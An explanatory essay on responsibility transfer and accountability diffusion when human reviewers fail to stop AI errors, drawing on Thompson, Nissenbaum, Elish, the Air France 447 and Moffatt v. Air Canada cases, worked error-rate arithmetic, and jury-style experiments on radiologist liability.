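# Who is blamed when a human reviewer did not stop an AI failure

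## What responsibility transfer and accountability diffusion mean

Organisations that use artificial intelligence for consequential work often assign a person to watch it. A radiologist confirms a program's findings on a scan; an insurance employee signs off a refusal that a program recommended; a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car. Each is a *reviewer*, someone whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and to correct or stop them when necessary. If the system causes harm that the reviewer did not prevent, somebody has to judge who should answer for it, and that judgment can go wrong in two ways.

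*Responsibility transfer* occurs when blame or legal liability moves from those who shaped a system to someone who had less control over it. *Accountability diffusion* occurs when so many people contribute to a result that none of them answers for it. Neither is specific to AI. The theory behind diffusion goes back to a 1980 article about government officials, and the best-known account of transfer is based on cases involving a nuclear reactor and an airliner.

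### The chain behind a decision

If a hospital buys a program to sort chest scans into "suspicious" and "normal", at least five parties influence what happens to each scan.

| Role | What the role controls | In the imagined hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the organisation that designs and builds the system | Training data, tolerated error rates, what the screen displays | Sets the score below which a scan counts as normal |
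| Deployer: the organisation that puts the system to use | Whether to use it, for what, and how staff work with it | Decides that one radiologist will check all "normal" scans |
| Manager | Workload, targets, the treatment of staff who slow down | Sets a daily quota |
| Operator | The running of the system from day to day | Loads the scans and starts the program |
| Reviewer | The last check on a single output | Signs off each scan |

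The operator and the reviewer are often the same person, as in a cockpit. Real chains tend to be longer than this one. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how one group may define the task and gather the data, another choose the type of model, another train many versions and pick one, and another monitor it after release. Many developers start from a general-purpose model trained by another company. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings and payments on their own, also involve toolmakers, platforms and cloud hosts. "Each controls a slice, none controls all of it," as a Singapore government technology official put it in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* The reviewer is closest to the harm but controls little, because other people have already decided how much time and information the reviewer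 has for the check.

Suppose the program marks a scan as normal although it shows an early tumour, the radiologist agrees late in a long shift, and the patient dies. This raises four separate questions, which people easily confuse.

Causal contribution is the broadest kind of responsibility. The developer's cut-off score, the manager's quota and the radiologist's signature all contributed to the death. Moral blame requires more and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, an ability to know and consider the likely consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The radiologist meets the causal part of the first condition, but it is unclear whether she could have known that this scan needed a second look, or could have slowed down without a reprimand.

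Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a person or body that can judge it and impose consequences. Cooper and colleagues take this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls the judging party a "forum". A forum may be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. The hospital's director may owe such an explanation just for holding the post, even if the director did nothing blameworthy. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The hospital may have to compensate the family even if nobody establishes which individual was at fault.

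Suppose further that the hospital suspends the radiologist and closes the file. Blame for the cut-off score and the quota has moved to her, which is transfer. If the family then asks who decided that one person could check so many scans, the developer may point to a contract that left staffing to the hospital, the manager to the budget, and the board to the developer's accuracy figures. Nobody answers for the decision, which is diffusion. Transfer can help to hide diffusion, because punishing one person makes it look as if someone has already answered. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a different situation, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. In the hospital, several people may well meet them, but nobody has made them explain themselves.

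### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave diffusion its classic name, "the problem of many hands", in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by holding the person at the top responsible, or by holding everyone responsible collectively. Thompson thought both responses distort the notion of responsibility, and proposed judging each person individually by what they caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

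His later restatement, *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), considers excuses that might defeat this test. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." That is often true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person it also excuses every replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. On this standard, the hospital manager is not excused because he did not foresee this particular missed tumour, if anyone setting such a quota should expect hurried checks to miss things. Thompson reads "I had no choice" as a claim that someone else fixed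 the options. It leaves some responsibility in place, but whoever assigns blame, including to a reviewer, must say which options were really open.

Thompson wrote in 1980 that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are too quick and arise mainly from the method of analysis. Thompson later came to hold that one can pursue individual responsibility much further than organisations usually try to. But he still thought that after a great oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm exceeds the sum of the individual faults. He assigned responsibility for the excess to the people who had the knowledge and power to change a defective organisation but didn't.

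People can also diffuse accountability deliberately. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report. It had ample information about who did what but declined to pass judgment on any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. As summarised by Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, she argued that the most visible cause of a computer accident is frequently far from the place where someone made the relevant decision. She traced this through several layers. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, and some modules come from outside. The finished system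 depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, so investigators may be unable to tell whether a fault is in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

Many hands was one of four barriers to accountability on her list. The others were treating "bugs" as a force of nature, blaming the computer itself, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has raised all four. A developer can present a wrong classification as the expected error of a statistical method, and a company that adapts another firm's general-purpose model inherits choices it never saw. They nonetheless call tracing such harms an addressable technical challenge, which seems right to the extent that somebody keeps records.

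### The moral crumple zone

The problem of many hands explains cases in which nobody answers for a failure, but not those in which one person near the controls gets nearly all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to crush in a collision. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, while what she calls the *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

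Elish argues that control of an aircraft or a power plant is shared, but formal responsibility has not spread in the same way. Engineers decide what the automation does and what the displays show, managers decide on training and maintenance, and the operator acts within the limits those decisions leave. Yet US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Automation leaves pilots monitoring for long stretches, which dulls their attention and erodes their skill at flying by hand. They must then take over at the worst moment, which people do badly. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly so long as it leaves the pilot the specified time to take control, so if the aircraft crashes after a correct handover, the only component that can have failed, on paper, is the human. Journalists and officials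 then focus on the last human mistake when they describe the accident. Elish allows that all this may happen without anyone intending it.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not help because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear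 Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish grants that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the word "human" left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known of the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through his sidestick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At an extreme angle, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose,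 the warning started again. The aircraft crashed four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed system feedback, training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news coverage, as Elish reads it, led with the pilots and mentioned only later that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had not yet replaced the sensors on this aircraft.

The French courts have since complicated this example. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the judges found "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, adds that the acquittal came with an acknowledgement of civil liability. The judgment therefore treated fault, criminal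 guilt and the duty to compensate as separate questions. On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports. The companies had blamed pilot error throughout. The presiding judge answered that the lower court had ignored the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", which is close to Elish's point. Each company received the maximum fine, 225,000 euros. The conviction is not final, because both companies told reporters they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Even so, blame placed on an operator in the first weeks can shift later, although here it took seventeen years.

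Elish's cases show that the pattern exists and make it understandable, but they don't show how common it is. She chose two famous accidents in which the operators were blamed, and estimating frequency would require a sample of accidents chosen without regard to who was blamed. Her evidence for public opinion is mostly a handful of American press reports. She also limits her claim to perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence liability.

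Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had assigned the fault, and because patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong. If she is right, responsibility is most likely to be transferred to a reviewer who could see some sign of trouble, in an accident that makes the news at once. Elish opens her article with a case that fits this description, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Responsibility for the Therac-25 accidents was still diffuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing,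 bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and the engineers who analysed the case found it hard to blame a single person.

### Blaming the machine

An organisation can also shift responsibility onto the system. Nissenbaum thought this was as misplaced as blaming the bullet in a shooting, because a bullet can cause harm but has no intentions and cannot be held responsible. The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

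In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow customers to apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days but got no refund, although an Air Canada representative admitted in an email that the chatbot's words had been "misleading".

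Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase that later retellings, including one in The Business Times, attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of a website for which Air Canada was responsible. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page, which would have made the customer responsible for reviewing the chatbot's answers. The tribunal member saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He did not ask which employee should have compared the chatbot's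 answers with the policy, and the claim did not require it. He ordered the company to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

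## When a reviewer who did not intervene can fairly be blamed

The tribunal in Moffatt's case could order Air Canada to pay without judging any employee. Where an organisation has assigned a reviewer, people do judge that person, usually for an omission, as when the radiologist did not reopen the scan or the safety driver did not brake. Omissions are harder to judge than acts because everyone is always failing to do countless things. Blaming someone for an omission is fair only if they had a duty to act, knew of the danger or could have found out, and had both the power to change the outcome and a reasonable chance to use it.

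In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) arrive at a similar list by asking instead when a reviewer reduces risk. They say the reviewer needs *causal power* over the system or its effects, *epistemic access* (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), *self-control* (the ability to choose a course and follow it through) and *fitting intentions* (wanting to do the job properly). They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible. They list no separate duty to act because they are writing about someone who already holds the role.

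If a reviewer has too little time or information to be effective, the deployer also has a weaker case for blaming her. The case for blame is clearest when a reviewer has power, knowledge and self-control but is ineffective because she does not care what happens. It is harder to judge a reviewer who wanted to do the job and could have caught the error but didn't. Responsibility in Sterz and colleagues' sense does not settle whether she is to blame, because a person can be responsible for a task, try properly and still fail. To blame her, one must also show that she took less care than she should have.

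### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose that, in the case of the radiologist and the missed tumour, a colleague at the next desk had the same scan open for a teaching session. He had the training, the time and a working override, but nobody had assigned the scan to him. He therefore did nothing wrong if he did not look closely, but he did do wrong if he noticed the tumour and kept quiet, because anyone who sees a grave danger and can avert it by speaking ought to speak.

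The radiologist herself had the duty, but she may have lacked the knowledge. She is excused if the tumour was indistinguishable from normal tissue on this image and the earlier scan that would have shown it growing was in another hospital's archive, which her software could not open. That excuse fails if she could have opened the earlier scan with one click and the hospital had told her to compare the two. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the task, and how much is enough varies with the setting.

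A reviewer may lack the power to intervene even when the software appears to offer it. Suppose she saw the tumour and clicked "disagree", but the software filed the program's verdict anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option" and give a broken stop button as another example. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as a button that halts a whole production line. A reviewer who says "I couldn't stop it" may mean either. If the option was real, she had the power to act, though serious drawbacks affect whether she had a reasonable chance to do so. In the tumour case, if the reviewer knew that her click did nothing, she could have telephoned the ward.

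A radiologist may have the duty, the images and a working override, but no reasonable chance to use them, because her quota allows twenty seconds a scan or she is in the sixteenth hour of a shift. Sterz and colleagues count severe sleep deprivation as a loss of self-control, and they say the same of monitoring so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They treat time pressure mainly as a threat to knowledge, and in extreme cases to power, as when an override works only for a split second. Blame also depends on who caused the problem. A hospital that scheduled her for sixteen hours has little standing to complain that she was tired, but a radiologist who arrived drunk should not have come to work.

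Each of these conditions can be partly met, in which case the reviewer is less to blame but not blameless. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a reviewer and a deployer who both had power, knowledge and self-control are both responsible for the same risk. They do not split a fixed amount of responsibility, so excusing the reviewer does not excuse the deployer. The deployer also influences how far the reviewer meets the conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control with stimulating work and autonomy, and in the drone experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice also felt less knowledgeable.

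### What one missed error proves

An example with invented figures shows how much a reviewer's reasonable chance of stopping an error depends on workload. She checks 300 cases in a 7.5-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. One case in a hundred is wrong, and she catches 60% of the wrong ones. On an average day she sees three errors and misses 1.2 of them. Each case has a 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, chance of being wrong and missed, so the chance that she misses no errors that day is 0.996 to the power of 300, or about 30%.

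| Share of errors she catches | Errors missed on an average day | Chance of a day without a miss | Chance of a five-day week without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 97% | 86% |

The calculation treats the cases as independent. If the program repeats one mistake on many similar cases, the average stays at 1.2, but the misses will bunch together, so more days will have none and some will have many.

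This reviewer will miss an error on seven days in ten, so a manager who disciplines her for a single miss is responding to a routine event. Even a replacement who caught 90% of errors would miss at least one in more than three-quarters of weeks. To let an error through only once in several months, the office needs fewer errors from the program, more time for each case or a second check.

One miss is also poor evidence of carelessness. A colleague who approves nearly everything unread might miss 90% of errors, while the careful reviewer misses 40%, so a single miss would be unsurprising from either. Over twenty working days, the colleague would miss about 54 errors and the careful reviewer about 24, which is enough to tell them apart. But somebody would have to re-check their work to learn those totals, and an investigation that begins with one harmful case may never cover the others.

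A single miss can still be negligent if she handled that case badly, for example by approving it without opening the file, skipping a comparison that her instructions required, or ignoring two figures that she noticed did not match. The quota is a weak excuse if there was a visible warning, because she could have given three suspicious cases ten minutes each and still had about 85 seconds for each of the others. It is a much better excuse if the wrong case looked just like the 297 right ones. She may also be at fault for saying nothing about a workload she knew to be unmanageable, if she could have complained without risking her job.

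### How well people catch errors

The 60% is invented, but an experiment on checking extracted figures gives some idea of real rates. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) showed 2,784 participants ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A figure that an AI had supposedly extracted appeared above each table, and participants had to accept it or mark it as wrong. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew where every error was.

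How many errors people caught depended on the kind of error. In the 2025 preprint, Beck and colleagues report that participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. One suggestion was correct, but seeing why required knowing two methods of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. An investigator who judges every miss by the average catch rate would therefore be too lenient with a reviewer who missed a swapped digit and too harsh with one who missed an error involving an obscure rule.

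The researchers also required a random half of the participants to type the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and offered a random half a bonus of 75 pence if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference. People who had to type the right value corrected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones stand, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% without the requirement, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. The abstract presents the drop in corrections as a failure of engagement, but the extra step made people more reluctant to object whether the suggestion was right or wrong. That reluctance would still matter in a hospital, where a missed tumour is much worse than a needless second look. Sterz and colleagues suspect a similar effect when reviewers must file a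 report after every override.

Time records were a poor guide to care. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table, whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who spent longest overall were somewhat more accurate in the statistical model, but they also raised more false alarms. A two-second approval in a log is good evidence that nobody read the file, but the difference between 50 and 70 seconds is very weak evidence of how carefully someone read it.

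Beck and colleagues' participants were crowdworkers. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested 1,339 Greek schoolteachers on a task from their own profession. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10. Some saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, and the teacher then entered a grade.

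When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who believed it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point gap. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, they found no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

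Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief in the algorithm's ability. This explanation is less well supported than the result, because they asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, and on average the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the human colleague in both situations.

These teachers met all four conditions for blame. The researchers had asked them for a fair grade, the checklist gave them the information they needed, they could enter any number, and they were under no time pressure. Yet even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place. They left more when it was attributed to an AI, but the label's effect was smaller than the error they left without it, which may have arisen because people stay close to any number they see first. In a real examination,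 it would be reasonable to expect a teacher to explain such a grade, but harder to call her negligent if most of her colleagues would have done much the same. Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the study doesn't show how teachers would do after grading dozens in an evening.

Neither experiment captures the effect of long experience with a system that is nearly always right. In Beck and colleagues' study, four of the last seven suggestions were wrong, whereas the reviewer in the invented office meets an error about once every two and a half hours. *Automation complacency* is a decline in how closely people monitor a system that usually works. A related effect, *automation bias*, is the habit of accepting the system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead people to do nothing because no alarm has sounded, or to follow wrong advice despite the evidence in front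 of them. According to research reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and it persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, since almost every check finds nothing. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". If most people's attention would lapse in a given job, we learn little about a reviewer from her lapse, and the deployer could have learned of the effect before designing the job. But complacency does not excuse a reviewer who deliberately stopped watching. Sterz and colleagues also cite evidence that people detect errors better after training that exposes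 them to a system's failures, so a reviewer who has had such training has less of an excuse.

### The responsibility gap

If these considerations excuse the reviewer, there may seem to be nobody left to blame. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is to blame for what a learning machine does. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible for one that does not. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the instructions what to expect, and so has control over the machine.

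A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer built a sound learning method but could not predict what the lift would do after months of adjusting itself. Its errors are not ordinary defects either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to answer for the outcome, so society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

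He considered adding a human reviewer but rejected the idea. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. He wrote that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. This goes too far, since a hospital may want a program to save an expert's time or give a second opinion. But he also noted that nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than the supervisor or acts too fast to follow. The public could blame a reviewer assigned to such a machine, but she would have no more control than the operator of the lift.

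Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one problem, the culpability gap, in which nobody is legitimately to blame for a harm. They add three more. A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software. A gap in active responsibility arises when the people who design or use a system do not see that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. None of these three requires a machine that learns. An organisation therefore achieves little by blaming its reviewer. The hospital may suspend the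 radiologist, but she still cannot tell the family why the program called the scan normal, and the people who bought it may still think that safety was someone else's concern.

The main reply to Matthias is that designers and deployers remain answerable for choosing to use an unpredictable system. He partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the dangers, but he calls that "a different point". For blame, it may be the more important point. Thompson's standard, that people answer for mistakes of a kind they should have expected, also applies to the hospital's directors. At the rates in the invented office, 264 errors would pass in a year of 220 working days. The directors have a duty to the patients, can measure the error rate, can hire a second reviewer or decline to buy the program, and have months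 to decide, so they meet the conditions for blame more fully than the radiologist does.

Matthias would answer that society cannot do without such systems, because simpler machines cannot handle the same tasks. If so, the directors' decision may be justified, but they still made it and can be asked to justify it. A real gap in blame remains when everybody took reasonable care and someone was hurt anyway. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept such gaps. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and society tolerates that if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would allow learning systems on similar terms, if the risk is as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable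 care means for a bridge, whereas people disagree about what it means for AI. The objection is fair, but it makes the developer's and deployer's duty to explain their precautions more important, since others cannot simply check them against an established code.

### Requiring reviewers, and keeping them

Many governments have responded to unreliable algorithms by requiring a person to oversee each decision. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes a researcher who co-wrote the study of Greek teachers, saying that people tend to assume this oversight works without testing it. Green had made the same complaint about 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can satisfy by having a person approve everything. Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding call for "meaningful"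 oversight, meaning that the person must be able to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information.

Green argues that the evidence is against all three. London police officers who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black. Understanding does not reliably help either. In several of the experiments Green reviews, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. This is a problem for Sterz and colleagues, who count explanations among the things that improve a reviewer's knowledge.

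He also concludes that a legal requirement for human oversight can itself cause responsibility transfer. Because a person signs each decision, officials and the public feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise distrust. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency's leaders, who chose it and designed the work around it, can blame a frontline employee who had little power over the choice or the design.

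A reviewer can even make matters worse. In the invented office, she stops 1.8 errors a day, but 297 of her 300 cases were right to begin with. If she wrongly overturned 1% of those, she would add about three errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital might gladly accept three unnecessary repeat scans to find two tumours, but a court should be less willing to accept three unjustified detentions.

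Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned reviewers can do what the agency expects of them, and to obtain public approval. He does not conclude that agencies should leave decisions to algorithms, and there are good reasons to keep reviewers where they pass that test. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified a system's errors, and Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Some designs also make better use of people. In one that Sterz and colleagues describe, the program produces a short list of answers, and a person chooses from it unless it has only one entry, in which case the program uses that answer. On certain tasks this made the combined decisions more accurate.

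Human reviewers can also be worth keeping for reasons other than accuracy. Several of the Greek teachers wrote that a fair grade may depend on a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances, which a grading program may have no information about. A person can consider these and explain to the pupil why they mattered. But a deployer that keeps reviewers for their judgment still has to measure what share of the system's errors they catch. If it finds that they catch 60% and leaves their workload unchanged, it has decided to let the other 40% through and should answer for that decision.

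## Whom people blame in experiments

People who assign blame, such as jurors and managers, may not ask whether a reviewer had the knowledge, power and opportunity to stop an error. Researchers study how people actually assign blame by giving them a short written case, called a vignette, varying one detail at random and comparing the answers.

A reviewer can fail to intervene in two ways. She may accept a wrong output, as when the program marks a scan as normal and the radiologist agrees. Or she may dismiss a correct alarm, as when the program flags a tumour and she decides nothing is there. The patient suffers the same harm, but a radiologist who dismissed an alarm was warned, so it is harder for her to say she could not have known. Of the two experiments on radiologists, the first compares these failures and the second covers only dismissed alarms. The later studies, of drone overseers and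 ordinary users of AI, are closer to the first case, accepting a wrong output, although the users had no formal duty to check anything.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the comparison in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one sued for missing a cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, counting a "no" as siding with the patient.

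In two of the versions, participants learned an error rate for the AI. In one, the AI had missed the abnormality too, and its *false omission rate* was 1%, meaning that 1 in 100 scans it calls normal is abnormal. In the other, the AI had found the abnormality, and its *false discovery rate* was 50%, meaning that half the scans it flags are normal.

| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, cancer |
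|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found fared about 17 points worse with participants than one who had worked without AI, and 23 points worse than one whose AI had also missed it. In the cancer case, the gaps were about 14 and 15 points. Agreeing with a wrong AI did not significantly change how the radiologist fared, unless participants also learned how rarely the AI made that mistake. This fits Elish's account of the Therac-25, in which the technicians escaped blame partly because they had little sign that anything was wrong.

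Some of the extra blame is reasonable. If a program found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible, which bears on whether the radiologist could have found it. Bernstein gives another explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. He thinks people tend to see AI as magic that gets everything right, so anyone who contradicts it looks careless. The effect of the error rates supports him, at least for the brain bleed. Participants who knew that half the AI's alarms were false blamed the radiologist no more than participants who had read about no AI.

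But a false discovery rate of 50% is a strange reason to excuse the radiologist, because it means that a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a real bleed, and a careful radiologist would look very hard at such a scan before dismissing the flag. Participants may not have reasoned this way. The researchers suggest that hearing about the AI's imperfection makes jurors more tolerant of perceptual mistakes in general. In the cancer case, disclosing the error rates lowered the share siding with the patient by only 7 and 6 points. If the five groups were of similar size, each had about 136 people, and chance alone can produce a ten-point gap between groups that small. So the evidence that disclosure helps the radiologist is much stronger in the bleed case than in the cancer case.

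The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's conduct matters, and published the result in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug against clots and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with its result.

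After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts give 41%. The single-reading figure is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which used the same hypothetical case, so the penalty for dismissing a correct alarm has now appeared in two experiments.

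The researchers changed two things at once. A radiologist who reads the scan twice spends more time on it, and she forms an opinion before the AI can influence her. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the early opinion may explain the result. Participants evidently gave her credit for the procedure, though one could argue that reading twice makes her conduct worse, since she had a second chance to see the bleed, with a warning, and still missed it.

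The hospital usually chooses that procedure. On these figures, a jury would be less sympathetic to a radiologist whose employer shows her the AI's result first to save time than to one who made the same mistake at a hospital with double reading. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Penn State that such findings are vital to anyone deciding whether to direct doctors to follow a certain workflow. They are vital for judging legal risk, but they aren't evidence that double reading finds more bleeds, because the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions that participants judged. A hospital that adopts double reading only to protect its staff in court may be paying for extra readings that don't help patients.

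Baird also told Penn State that if radiologists know that wrongly disagreeing with the AI will count against them, they have a reason to go along with its alarms even when they think it is mistaken. Patients then undergo scans and tests they do not need, and there would be many of these if half of the system's alarms were false.

### Telling people that the machine cannot be at fault

Participants in the study by Bernstein and colleagues could judge only the radiologist. They could not say that the hospital or the developer was also at fault, so their answers cannot show blame shifting from one party to another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let participants divide the fault. Their study examined whom people blame when they first blame an AI system and then learn that the law does not allow this, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay compensation.

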